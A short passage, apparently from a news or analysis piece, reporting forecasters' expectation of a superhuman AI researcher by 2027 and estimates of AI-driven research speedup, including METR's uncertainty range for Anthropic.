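Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% in even the forecasters' most aggressive model. All of the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

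They used several methods, and the dates vary less than one might expect. Their main model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, and most of these ignore any further acceleration from AI. But several of the methods rest on the same few measurements from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI is responsible for 80% of that speedup, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times.
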